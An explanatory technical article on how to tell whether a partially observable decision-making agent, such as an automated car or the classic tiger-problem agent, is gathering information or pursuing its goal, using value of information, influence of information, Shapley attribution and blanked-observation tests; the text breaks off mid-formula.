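# Explaining why an agent gathers information instead of pursuing its goal: the value and influence of information

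## Agents that act without seeing everything

An automated car at a red light stays where it is for a moment after the light turns green. It may be checking the signal, since a single camera report can be wrong and looking a little longer would settle whether the light has changed. Or it may have another reason to wait, such as a pedestrian still on the crossing. Someone watching from the pavement can't tell which. In *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information*, Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) describe such a pause in a real test vehicle and propose a method, sequential information probing, for telling the two explanations apart.

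The problem belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to give people usable reasons for what automated systems do. Much of this work explains single outputs, such as why a program labelled a photograph a cat. A self-driving car, however, makes a chain of choices, each of which changes what it will see next. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such chains raise difficulties that single decisions do not. One is that an agent (anything that repeatedly chooses actions to earn reward) may take an action only to help it choose better later. Identifying such actions requires a model of the agent's goal and what it knows.

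### The decision model

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has seven parts:

- a set of states S, each a complete description of the situation, made up of features such as the colour of the light or the presence of a car in the next lane;
- a set of actions A, such as go, wait and turn;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′;
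- a reward function R(s, a), the number the agent earns for taking action a in state s, with a large penalty for a collision, say, and a gain for getting across;
- a set of observations O, the readings that the sensors can return;
- an observation function Ω(a, s′, o), the probability of reading o once action a has led to state s′;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ.

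"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent could see the state directly, the last two sets of sensor parts would be unnecessary and the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives two reasons why the agent often cannot see the state directly. Different states may produce the same reading, as when a robot stands before one of three identical doors, and the sensor may be noisy, so the same state can produce different readings.

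Since the agent never sees the state, it works from a belief b, a probability for every possible state. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Ω(a, s′, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the action, the factor in front gives more weight to states that make the new reading likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a sensor reports the light correctly 80% of the time and a car starts out undecided between red and green, one report of green raises the probability of green from 0.5 to 0.8. A second report of green raises it to about 0.94 if the light has not changed and the errors are independent, so the car gains information about the light by standing still.

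An agent's actions can change its beliefs even when the observation that follows looks uninformative. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example with four squares in a row and the goal on the third. The other three squares look identical, and a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of these three squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent can infer that it is probably on square four.

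A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns to each belief an action, or a probability for each action. The value function V(b) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts from belief b and follows its policy. It splits into the reward expected now and the value of whatever belief comes next:

V(b) = R(b, π(b)) + γ Σ Pr(b′ | b, π(b)) V(b′)

Here R(b, a) is the reward for action a averaged over the states that b allows, and the sum runs over the possible next beliefs b′. The action value Q(b, a) is the expected reward from taking action a now, whether or not the policy recommends it, and following the policy from then on. It is given by the same formula with π(b) replaced by a. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q at every belief.

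### Paying for an observation

A reading brings no reward by itself, but it has value through the term for the next belief, because an agent that is more certain of the state can usually choose better. In Spaan's geometric description, the value function of the best policy is convex, highest towards the corners of the belief space, where the agent is certain of the state, and lower in between. An action that moves the belief towards a corner can therefore be worth taking even if it reduces the immediate reward. In one of Spaan's examples, stopping a machine to inspect it reduces production but may still be the best action.

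Suppose a truck blocks a car's view of a traffic light, and the car believes with probability 0.8 that the light is green. Going gives a reward of 10 if the light is green and −100 if it is red. Taking another road gives 0. Standing still gives −1 and reveals nothing, while edging forward gives −2 and reveals the colour for certain. The light does not change, and later rewards are not discounted. The expected reward for going at once is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. After edging forward, the car can cross if the light is green and take the other road if it is red, so the expected total reward is −2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 6. No other first action has an expected total this high, so the best policy begins with an action whose immediate reward is negative.

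Exact planning of this kind is feasible only for small problems. A popular approximation replaces Q with the fully informed value, Q_MDP, which is the expected reward if all uncertainty about the state vanished after the current step. To compute it, one solves the problem for an agent that sees everything and averages the resulting action values over the belief.

| Action | True value Q | Fully informed value Q_MDP |
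|---|---|---|
| Go | −12 | −12 |
| Take another road | 0 | 0 |
| Stand still | 5 | 7 |
| Edge forward and look | 6 | 6 |

The shortcut ranks standing still first. It assumes that the colour will be plain a moment later whatever the car does, so looking gains nothing for its extra penalty of 1. But a moment later the truck is still there and the belief is still 0.8, so the same calculation recommends standing still again, and so on forever. An agent that plans this way never accepts an extra penalty to get information. It may well take an informative action when that action is the least penalised way to let a step pass, and an onlooker could easily mistake the delay for caution.

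Mahmud and colleagues also use the fully informed value to set an upper limit on the value of information, the reward an agent would gain if someone revealed given features to it. The correct limit depends on when the information arrives. If a passer-by told the car the colour before its first action, the car could expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. This is more than the 7 in the table because under Q_MDP the agent still chooses its current action without knowing the colour. For information that arrives before the first action, the correct upper limit is therefore 8.

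### Epistemic and pragmatic action

A POMDP does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this a merit of the model, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. Planning requires only the total value of each action. Explaining an action to an observer also requires knowing how much each effect contributes to that value, which a single Q-value does not show.

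The terms "pragmatic action" and "epistemic action" come from cognitive science. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) call an action pragmatic if its primary function is to bring the agent physically closer to its goal. An epistemic action is a physical action that uncovers information that is hidden or hard to compute mentally. It reduces the memory or number of mental steps a task requires, or makes an error less likely. Scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite and leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder are both epistemic actions.

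Kirsh and Maglio's evidence came from Tetris, a video game in which pieces fall one at a time down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high. The player can shift a piece left or right, turn it by 90 degrees or drop it at once, and scores by filling complete rows. Time is short, so a player who decided where a piece should go before moving it should waste few keystrokes. Kirsh and Maglio logged the timing of every keystroke and compared the logs with what such a player would do. An L-shaped piece has four orientations, enters in a random one and should need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned it more than that, and they also turned other pieces more than expected.

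Kirsh and Maglio doubt that the extra turns are false starts, in which a player acts on a first guess and then corrects it. Some turns came within 100 milliseconds, before the shape was fully in view and before anyone could have had a sensible guess. Turning a half-hidden shape exposes the rest of it 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players also made more of these early turns when the visible part and its column together left the shape's identity open, although none of them reported noticing that different shapes enter in different columns. There is no reason to expect false starts to follow that pattern.

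Players may also turn a shape on the screen instead of turning it in their minds. A keypress can rotate a shape in about 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated, from a pilot test with three players, that rotating it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. These figures show that rotating on the screen would save time, but they don't show that players use it to replace mental rotation.

In the study's clearest example of acting to gather information, players moved the shape to the side wall and back before about 1% of drops, apparently counting squares to check the column. The round trip returned the shape to where it had been, so it brought no physical progress. These trips tended to come before longer drops, where it is easier to misjudge the column by eye. Intermediate players dropped shapes from about 13 squares up on average, but from about 19 after a trip to the wall; for experts,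 the figures were 15.7 and 20.1.

Later work disputes Kirsh and Maglio's claim that experts perform more epistemic actions. In *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) recorded 173 games by 59 players, from beginners to a man who passed a million points. Possible epistemic actions nearly disappeared among the best players, and no player who scored over 100,000 moved a shape to the wall and back in more than 2% of turns. These results are consistent with the earlier figure of 1%, but they count against the claim about expertise. Destefano and colleagues also point out that a player who moves toward the wall and comes back may have spotted a better place for the shape. The drop heights are some evidence against this explanation, since the shape keeps falling while a player changes their mind and should then drop from lower down, but keystrokes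 alone cannot rule it out.

The two groups also disagree about the definition. Destefano and colleagues do not count early turning as epistemic because it reveals something that thought alone could not have supplied, which makes it a normal part of any good plan. In a POMDP, by contrast, an information-seeking action is one that uncovers what the sensors have not yet shown. Saving mental work has no value in the model because the agent revises its belief without effort. Of the behaviours in the Tetris study, early turning fits the POMDP sense best, and acting to avoid mental rotation falls outside it.

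Many actions both gather information and pursue the goal, so they can't be classed as only one or the other. Kirsh and Maglio concede that in Tetris, turning a shape in the direction it needs to go anyway may also help the player recognise it. The essay *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* compares two small grid worlds. In the first, called a T-maze, the agent starts midway between two possible goals and can learn which is real only from a square on the far side, so its best opening moves lead away from both. In the second, any of three corners may hold the goal, and the agent finds out by stepping on them, so walking to a corner is both a test and an attempt to reach the goal. The essay concludes that epistemic and pragmatic value are better treated as two dimensions of an action than as opposite ends of one scale. The same holds for software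 agents built on language models. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) remark in *Before Agents Decide* that the surface form of such an agent's action does not show its purpose.

### Dividing the credit among features

If watching the action is not enough, one can change what the agent knows and see what difference it makes. For the car at the light, this means revealing the light's colour in a copy of the car's decision model and measuring how much the expected reward rises. Usually several features are hidden at once, and their effects do not simply add up. For example, knowing that the light is green may not help a driver much if they cannot tell whether an oncoming car is about to turn.

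Mahmud and colleagues divide the joint effect by the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing out what a group earns together. One adds the features one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive. For a set N of features and a function v that gives the worth of revealing any group of them, feature i receives

Cᵢ = (1 / |N|!) Σ [v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G)]

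where the sum runs over all orders and G is the group already present when i arrives.

Suppose that revealing feature A alone is worth 1, revealing B alone is worth 2, and revealing both is worth 5. If A is revealed first, it adds 1 and B then adds 4. If B is revealed first, it adds 2 and A then adds 3. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, which gives A a credit of (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 and B a credit of (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. These credits sum to 5, the worth of both features together. Crediting each feature with its worth alone would give a total of only 3, and crediting each with what it adds when revealed last would give 7. Mahmud and colleagues chose the Shapley value largely because its credits always sum to the total worth.

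Applying the rule requires computing the worth of every group of features. Two features form 4 groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024. Each credit is also an average, so it can differ from the improvement a feature brings on its own. Feature A's credit of 2 is the average of 1 and 3, and a developer who revealed only A to the car would see an improvement of 1.

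## The tiger problem: an agent that listens before it opens a door

An agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a prize, and at the start either arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open a door or first listen for the tiger. Listening carries a small penalty and sometimes places the tiger behind the wrong door. Kaelbling and colleagues used this puzzle to show how a POMDP policy balances acting against gathering information. The puzzle is also small enough that readers can calculate by hand the two measures Mahmud and colleagues propose for explaining behaviour, the value of information and the influence of information.

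The version below keeps the original numbers. Opening the tiger's door gives −100, opening the other door gives +10, and listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. This version adds a fourth action, leaving, which gives +2. Opening a door or leaving ends the game, and later rewards count in full. The results for this version are calculated from these rules, not taken from published findings.

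### When the agent stops listening

A hint to the left and a hint to the right cancel out, so the agent's belief depends only on the lead, meaning how many more hints have pointed to one side than to the other. Every extra hint of lead multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67. If the tiger is on the leading side with probability p, opening the opposite door has an expected reward of

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

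| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on the leading side | Expected reward for opening now | Expected reward under the best policy | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45.00 | 5.16 | Listen |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.50 | 6.16 | Listen |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 7.84 | Listen |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.40 | 9.40 | Open the opposite door |

The best policy listens until one side leads by three hints. The agent then opens the safe door with probability 0.9945, which makes opening worth 9.40. Each hint moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average. When the agent stops, this lead is +3 with probability 0.9945 and −3 otherwise, which averages 2.97. The agent therefore listens about 2.97 / 0.70 = 4.24 times on average. Each listen reduces the reward by 1, so the whole policy is worth 9.40 − 4.24 = 5.16.

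Stopping at a lead of two would be worth 3.99, stopping at four 4.19, and leaving at once 2. The agent should not go on past three, because even knowing for certain where the tiger is would then raise its expected reward only from 9.40 to 10, and another hint would reduce its reward by 1.

In the original game, the tiger moves behind a random door after each opening, and play continues. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with one decision left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With two decisions left, it should always listen first, because opening a door would leave it with no information about the tiger's new location on its last turn. Over a long discounted game, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two hints rather than three, partly because listening delays the next prize. In a repeated game, stopping at a lead of two earns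 about 1.08 per turn, compared with about 0.98 for a lead of three, although stopping at three earns more per round.

### The value of information

The concept of the value of information goes back to *Information Value Theory* (1966), a paper by Ronald Howard, a pioneer of operations research. Howard measured the worth of information by how much reward a decision-maker would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve the uncertainty. As *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* recounts, he thought Claude Shannon's theory of information had an important defect. It measures uncertainty in bits, but two processes with the same number of bits can have very different economic consequences.

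The tiger problem shows the defect. Before any hint, the agent's uncertainty about the tiger is one bit, and it would still be one bit if the penalty for meeting the tiger were 1 instead of 100. With the smaller penalty, however, the best policy would be to listen once and then open a door, which is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1 − 1 = 7.35. Knowing the tiger's location from the start would add 2.65 to that, compared with 4.84 when the penalty is 100.

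Mahmud and colleagues extend this idea to an agent that makes a series of decisions. For a belief b, a set of features F and a number of steps K, they define

VoI(b, F, K) = E[V_F,s(b, K)] − V(b)

V(b) is the agent's expected reward when it has belief b and nothing is revealed to it. V_F,s(b, K) is its expected reward if the true state is s and someone reveals the features in F to it for the next K steps. Revealing a feature's value removes every state with a different value from the belief and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The agent then follows the best policy given this extra information. Since the true state is unknown, the formula averages over the states, weighting each by the probability the agent assigns to it.

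The tiger problem has one hidden feature, the tiger's position. If the agent learns it before acting, it opens the safe door and earns 10 wherever the tiger is, so

VoI = 10 − 5.16 = 4.84

The tiger does not move, so revealing its location once is enough for the whole game. The method can also reveal a feature over several steps, because hidden traffic moves. Mahmud and colleagues' upper limit on VoI fails here, as it did for the car behind the truck. The fully informed value is 10 − 1 = 9, so the limit is 9 − 5.16 = 3.84, which is less than the true VoI.

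As hints accumulate, VoI falls to 3.84 at a lead of one, 2.16 at two and 0.60 at three. It is still above zero when the agent opens a door, because the tiger has a probability of about 0.0055 of being behind it. If it is, a warning would be worth 110, the difference between −100 and +10, and 0.0055 × 110 is about 0.60.

VoI averages over the agent's own belief, so it measures the gain the agent should expect, which may be far from the actual gain. After three misleading hints, the VoI is only 0.60 even though the agent is about to lose 100. A developer can therefore conclude from a low VoI that the agent is confident, but not that it is right.

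### The influence of information

VoI belongs to a situation and does not say why the agent took a particular action in it. For that, Mahmud and colleagues define the influence of information, which compares how probable an observed behaviour is with and without the revealed features:

IoI = −log₂ [P(behaviour | features revealed) / P(behaviour | features hidden)]

A score of 1 bit means that the behaviour becomes half as likely once the agent knows the features, and a score of 2 bits means a quarter as likely. A negative score means that it becomes more likely. The probability of a behaviour is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions, of the changes in the world and of the observations. Those for the world and the observations are the same in both cases and cancel out. What remains is a sum over the agent's actions:

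IoI = Σₜ [log₂ π(aₜ | bₜ) − log₂ π_F(aₜ | bₜ,F)]

Here π is the original policy, π_F is the policy of the informed agent, and bₜ,F is the belief at step t after the revelation. An observer does not see the true states either, so the score is an average over the states consistent with the observations.

An agent that always takes the best action gives every other action a probability of zero, which would make the score infinite for any action the informed agent never takes. Mahmud and colleagues therefore smooth the probabilities by giving the best action 1 − ε and dividing ε equally among the others. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the best action has probability 0.9 and each of the others has 0.1 / 3, or about 0.033.

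Suppose the agent listens three times, hears the tiger on the left each time and opens the right-hand door. Listening is the best action for an agent that does not know where the tiger is, so each listen has probability 0.9. An agent that knows should open the safe door, so for that agent each listen has probability 0.033. The score for one listen is

log₂(0.9 / 0.033…) = log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits

Opening the door scores only about 0.03 bits on average. With probability 0.9945 the door is safe and the informed agent would open it too, so the score is 0. Otherwise the tiger is behind it and the score is 4.75 bits. The three listens therefore account for nearly all of the 14.3-bit total, as they should.

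Suppose instead that the agent opens a door without listening first. The probability of this is 0.033 for an uninformed agent, but 0.9 for an informed one if the door is safe. The score, averaged over the tiger's two possible positions, is about −2.4 bits. Knowing the tiger's position makes this behaviour more likely, so an observer might reasonably suspect that the agent has a source of information missing from the model.

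The size of these scores depends on the smoothing. With ε = 0.01, the best action has probability 0.99 and each of the others 0.0033, so a listen scores log₂ 297, or about 8.2 bits, even though the agent's policy is the same as before. With this kind of smoothing, IoI in effect counts the decisions that knowledge would have changed and multiplies the count by a constant the analyst chose, so a harmless delay gets the same score as a fatal mistake.

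Mahmud and colleagues also allow a policy in which the probability of each action is proportional to e^Q(b,a), so better actions are more likely. With the best policy's action values, a first listen then scores only about 1.8 bits, because an agent that knows where the tiger is loses only 1 unit of reward by listening. But this score depends on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the best policy would not change, but the same listen would score about 14.4 bits. In either version, IoI can rank actions within one model, but a single score in bits means little on its own.

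### Leaving out of caution

Now suppose that the reward for leaving is 6 instead of 2. The agent does better to leave at once, without learning anything about the tiger, because it can expect only about 5.41 if it listens first and then acts as well as possible. An agent that knew where the tiger was would open the safe door for 10, so the probability of leaving is 0.9 for the uninformed agent and 0.033 for the informed one. The IoI of leaving is therefore 4.75 bits, exactly the same as for listening.

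Mahmud and colleagues argue that IoI helps to distinguish information-seeking from goal-oriented behaviour, because an agent that already has the information is less likely to go looking for it. This is true of listening, but other behaviour also becomes less likely when the agent is better informed. For example, a driver who takes a long detour because a bridge may be closed would use the bridge if they knew it was open, but they don't find out whether it is by taking the detour. A high IoI shows that an action depends on the agent's ignorance, but not whether the agent is trying to reduce that ignorance or protect itself against the consequences.

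The other way of smoothing, which sets the probability of an action proportional to e^Q(b,a), makes the confusion worse. Leaving for a reward of 6 then scores about 5.6 bits, while listening in the original game scores about 1.8. The cautious action scores about three times as high as the one that gathers information, because an informed agent loses 4 in reward by leaving and only 1 by listening unnecessarily.

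VoI alone doesn't determine whether the agent will listen either. When leaving gives a reward of 6, revealing the tiger's location would raise the agent's expected reward from 6 to 10, so VoI is 4. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that a high VoI makes an agent more likely to seek the information. But VoI measures the gain from a perfect answer with no penalty, and the agent can get only imperfect hints, at a penalty of 1 each. In this game, the hints add less to the agent's expected reward than the penalties subtract.

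### Blanking out the observation

A second test separates the two explanations. It replaces the observation that follows the action with a blank reading, leaves the action's effects and penalty unchanged, and recomputes the best policy. If the agent no longer takes the action, the observation was its reason for taking it.

When leaving gives a reward of 2 and the observations are blank, listening reduces the agent's reward by 1 and provides no information. The agent therefore no longer listens, because its best choice is to leave at once. When leaving gives a reward of 6, the agent leaves whether or not its observations are blank, since it would not have used them.

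| | Leaving pays 2 | Leaving pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best first action | Listen | Leave |
| Expected reward with the tiger's position revealed | 10 | 10 |
| Expected reward with ordinary hints | 5.16 | 6 |
| Expected reward with blank readings | 2 | 6 |
| VoI | 4.84 | 4 |
| IoI of the first action, with ε = 0.1 | 4.75 bits | 4.75 bits |
| Gain from the agent's own observations | 3.16 | 0 |
| Best first action with blank readings | Leave | Leave |

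The last two rows distinguish the cases, unlike the two above them. VoI and IoI compare the agent with one that knows more. The blanked-observation test compares it with one that learns less, and only this comparison depends on what the agent can find out by its own actions.

For the test to work, the readings must stay blank for as long as the agent could otherwise use them. If only the first listen is blank and later ones work normally, the agent can lose 1 on the blank listen and then carry on as before, for a total of 5.16 − 1 = 4.16. This is more than the 2 it would get for leaving, so listening is still its best first action, and the test doesn't reveal the agent's reason for listening.

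*On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* reaches a similar conclusion. It defines the epistemic value of an action as the difference between its normal value and its value if the agent sees no outcomes, either for k steps or forever. The paper argues for the permanent version because a single observation may reveal nothing. In the T-maze, for example, hiding only the first observation on the way to the informative square would make no difference.

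But permanent blanking gives an action credit for observations that come long after it. In the T-maze experiment, the correct first move, down towards the informative square, had an epistemic value of 4.5. The move up reveals nothing, but it had an epistemic value of 4.1 because the agent could still turn round and collect the information later. Comparing the actions is therefore more useful than looking at either figure alone. In the essay's results, the two best opening moves had the same value without observations, so the difference in epistemic value was the only reason to go down.

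An agent would still take some actions if their readings were blank, even though the information adds to their value. One example is walking to a corner that may hold the goal. An explanation of such an action should report how much value it loses without the readings, as well as whether the agent would still take it.

### Planning with and without observations

Planning researchers use the same comparison to save computing time. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) starts from the number of possible histories a planner must consider. With |A| actions and |O| observations, there are (|A| · |O|)^d histories of d steps, but only |A|^d if the planner ignores observations. For four actions, two observations and six steps, ignoring observations reduces the number of histories from 262,144 to 4,096.

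A closed-loop plan chooses each action in the light of the observations so far. An open-loop plan fixes the actions in advance and only predicts how the state will change. Laouar and colleagues begin with a definition of the value of information as the difference between the two:

VOI(b) = V_closed(b) − V_open(b)

The value of information is never negative, because a closed-loop agent can always ignore what it sees. In the tiger problem it is 5.16 − 2 = 3.16, the gain from the agent's own observations in the table above. Mahmud and colleagues use the same name for the 4.84 that the agent would gain from a revelation, so readers comparing results from the two papers have to check which quantity each one reports.

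The definition compares an agent that always observes with one that never does. Laouar and colleagues want a planner that decides at each belief whether to use the next observation, so they calculate the value of ignoring only that observation and acting optimally afterwards. The planner ignores the observation if doing so loses at most a fraction κ of the closed-loop value. In the tiger problem, with many steps left, ignoring the first hint loses 1 out of 5.16, or about 19%, so a planner with κ = 0.01 would use the hint.

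Laouar and colleagues build this choice into the model by giving every action two versions with identical effects and rewards. One returns the usual observation and the other always returns a blank. This is the same change as in the blanked-observation test, but they use it to plan faster rather than to explain behaviour. An observer could measure how much the next observation matters by the difference in value between the two versions.

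They also prove a limit on how much reward the shortcut can lose. If no single reward is larger than R_max in size, the loss over d steps is at most

κ · R_max / (1 − γ) · (1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

This guarantee is loose. For a long game with γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.01, it permits a loss of up to 20% of the largest total reward any agent could earn. At κ = 0.05 it permits losing all of it, so only experiments can justify larger values of κ.

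The planner, VOIMCP, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible futures from the current belief, records the average reward that follows each action, and spends more simulations on actions that look good or that it has rarely tried. Before comparing actions, it subtracts a fraction κ of the average reward from each version of an action that comes with real observations. The search therefore branches on observations only where they seem to add enough reward. With a fixed κ, the estimates approach the value of the adaptive policy as the number of simulations grows. If κ shrinks at a suitable rate during the search, they approach the value of the best policy.

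Laouar and colleagues tested VOIMCP on three simulated tasks: following a moving target on a 10 × 10 grid, collecting valuable rocks while avoiding bad ones, and tagging a moving target among obstacles. The tagging task has about 1.5 million possible observations. They allowed between 100 and 1,000 simulated futures for each decision and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. VOIMCP had a higher average reward than its three competitors on every task. It also searched deeper than the other two planners that branch on observations.

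One of the competitors, PO-UCT, is the standard search method that VOIMCP builds on. Another competitor ignores observations when it plans, and it did better than PO-UCT on the rock-collecting task. PO-UCT divided its simulations among so many possible noisy readings that it could not look far ahead. A planner with limited time may therefore do better by ignoring information that would help a planner with unlimited time.

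The remaining competitor, I-UCB POMCP, favours actions with unpredictable observations, on the assumption that these reduce uncertainty. Laouar and colleagues report that it did worst on all three tasks, and suggest that it sought observations irrelevant to the reward. If so, this is a practical example of Howard's objection to measuring information in bits. However, the comparison is slightly uneven because they tuned the main search settings of VOIMCP and PO-UCT for these tasks but took I-UCB POMCP's from an earlier paper.

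The results do not depend on a precise value of κ. In the supplement, Laouar and colleagues report that values from 0.01 to 0.2 consistently beat the competitors, and that letting κ shrink during the search improved rewards by at most 2.5% to 4.1%, depending on the task. They expect the method to do badly when the search is slow to discover that information is valuable. The planner may then keep choosing actions with blank readings and never find the better plan. An explanation based on the planner's estimates would have the same weakness, because an observation with a low estimated value could be useless, or the search may not yet have found a use for it.

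## A car at a crossroads: revealing hidden traffic for several steps

Mahmud and colleagues introduce sequential information probing (SIP) with a car at a crossroads. Hidden traffic, unlike the tiger, keeps moving, so a driver who can see that a lane is clear now may not know whether it will still be clear after pulling out. SIP can therefore reveal features for several steps in a row.

The car can leave by G1, a faster exit straight ahead, or by G2, a slower exit to the right. At each step it waits, moves forward or turns. Other cars may come along the near lane, L2, which the car has to enter first, and along the far lane, L1. The sensors take time to estimate the traffic in either lane. Their estimates improve while the car waits and get worse when it moves.

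A car that could see everything would wait for the near lane to clear and then move into the intersection. It would then continue straight if the far lane was clear, or quickly turn off to the slower exit if it was not. The real car waits until it is confident that the near lane is clear and then turns directly towards the slower exit. It does not try for the faster exit because its estimate of the far lane would get worse as soon as it moved, and waiting in the middle of the intersection to improve the estimate would be dangerous.

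If someone reveals both lanes for one step, the car still takes the slower exit, but it sometimes gets there sooner because it does not have to wait for its estimate to improve. If someone reveals them for several steps, the car behaves much like one that sees everything, and it sometimes takes the faster exit. (The paper swaps the labels of the two lanes in places, but its description of the fully sighted car makes clear which is which.)

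### The crossroads in numbers

The paper gives no rewards or probabilities for this example. The rules below use invented numbers that reproduce the same pattern and are simple enough to check by hand:

- At the start, each lane is occupied with probability 0.5. Any car in the near lane passes within one step, and no other car follows it. The far lane changes at random, so at every step it is blocked with probability 0.5, whatever it was before.
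- At the stop line, waiting gives −1. Turning takes the slower exit and gives 4. Moving forward gives 0 and brings the car to the middle. Turning or moving while the near lane is occupied causes a collision, which gives −100.
- In the middle, only one exit is safe. It is the faster exit, worth 10, if the far lane is clear, and the slower exit, worth 3, if the far lane is blocked. Trying the wrong one gives −100, and stopping in the middle gives −20.
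- The game ends when the car leaves, collides or stops in the middle. The sensors give no useful reading in so short a time, and later rewards count in full.

Without help, the car should wait once and then turn, for a total of −1 + 4 = 3. Turning at once would give an expected total of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 100 = −48. Moving to the middle would be a mistake even after the near lane has cleared, because the car could not tell which exit was safe, and its best option there would be to stop, for −20. If the car could see the far lane from the middle, it would always choose the safe exit, and the middle would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5.

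| Steps revealed | Near lane clear at the start | Near lane occupied at the start | Expected reward | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait, then turn | Wait, then turn | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Turn at once | Wait, then turn | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Move to the middle, then take the safe exit | Wait, then turn | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 or more | Move to the middle, then take the safe exit | Wait, move to the middle, then take the safe exit | 6 | 3 |

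Revealing the hidden traffic for one step saves the car an unnecessary wait but never gets it to the faster exit. It shows the far lane before the car moves, but the car needs to know what the lane will be like afterwards. A developer who relied on a single-step test would conclude that information about the far lane has no value. Repeating the test at every point of the car's normal route would not help, because that route never goes through the middle.

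The influence of information (IoI) measures how much less likely a behaviour becomes when features are revealed. It also fails to detect the effect of hidden traffic when the lanes are revealed for only one step. Suppose the car moves forward twice and reaches the faster exit without a collision, so both lanes must have been clear when it entered them. With the smoothing used for the tiger problem (ε = 0.1) and three actions, the best action has probability 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. An uninformed car makes each of these moves with probability 0.05, and so does a car that sees the lanes for one step, so the IoI is 0. A car that sees the lanes for two steps makes each move with probability 0.9, so the IoI is 2 × log₂(0.05 / 0.9), or about −8.3 bits.

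### The algorithm

SIP compares two models. One is the agent's own decision model, called the original. The other is the mirror model, a copy in which the agent can see a chosen group of features perfectly. Everything else about the mirror, including the rewards, the possible actions and the way traffic moves, is the same as in the original. The procedure is:

1. Copy the original model and choose a group of features to reveal in the copy.
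2. Start the agent in the mirror with its current belief and let it act for the chosen number of steps.
3. Return it to the original with whatever belief it has by then, and let it carry on without help.
4. Subtract the result for an agent that stayed in the original throughout. For the value of information (VoI), the result is the expected reward. For IoI, it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed behaviour.
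5. Repeat this for every group of features.
6. Divide the total effect among the individual features by their Shapley values.

A patent granted to Nissan North America and the University of Massachusetts, *Vehicle decision making using sequential information probing* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Witwicki and colleagues, 2026), describes the same loop and adds a last step, in which the results may change how the vehicle makes decisions. For example, the vehicle might prioritize learning about features with a high VoI. This change would worsen a policy that is already the best one for the car's model, because such a policy already accounts for everything the car could learn by its own actions. The step therefore makes sense only if the car's policy or model is imperfect.

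With n features there are 2ⁿ groups, including the empty group, which gives the original model. The two lanes form four groups, so they need three mirror models. Ten features can be added in 3,628,800 orders, but a feature's contribution depends only on which features were added before it, not on their order. The results for the 1,024 groups are therefore enough to calculate the Shapley values.

For the crossroads, the results for each group are:

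| Steps revealed | Near lane only | Far lane only | Both lanes | Share of near lane | Share of far lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Seeing only the far lane for two steps is useless because the car has to wait one step for the near lane to clear and use the second to move to the middle, by which time it can no longer see the far lane. With three steps, it can still see the far lane when it reaches the middle. The near lane therefore has the larger share for a two-step probe, but the far lane's share is five times the near lane's for a three-step probe.

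An explanation that ranks features should therefore state how many steps it revealed them for. Mahmud and colleagues do not give a rule for choosing this number. At the crossroads, the number has to cover the whole manoeuvre, including any wait before it. A developer who doesn't know in advance how long the manoeuvre takes can increase the number until the results stop changing.

### Calculating the probed value

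Let F be the revealed group of features, s the true state and K the number of revealed steps that remain. The agent first updates its belief b with what it has just learned. If F(x) stands for the values of those features in state x, the new belief is

b_F,s(x) = b(x) / Σ b(y) if F(x) = F(s), and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over the states y with F(y) = F(s). When K reaches 0, the agent learns nothing more in this way and keeps its ordinary belief. The expected reward with K steps of revelation is

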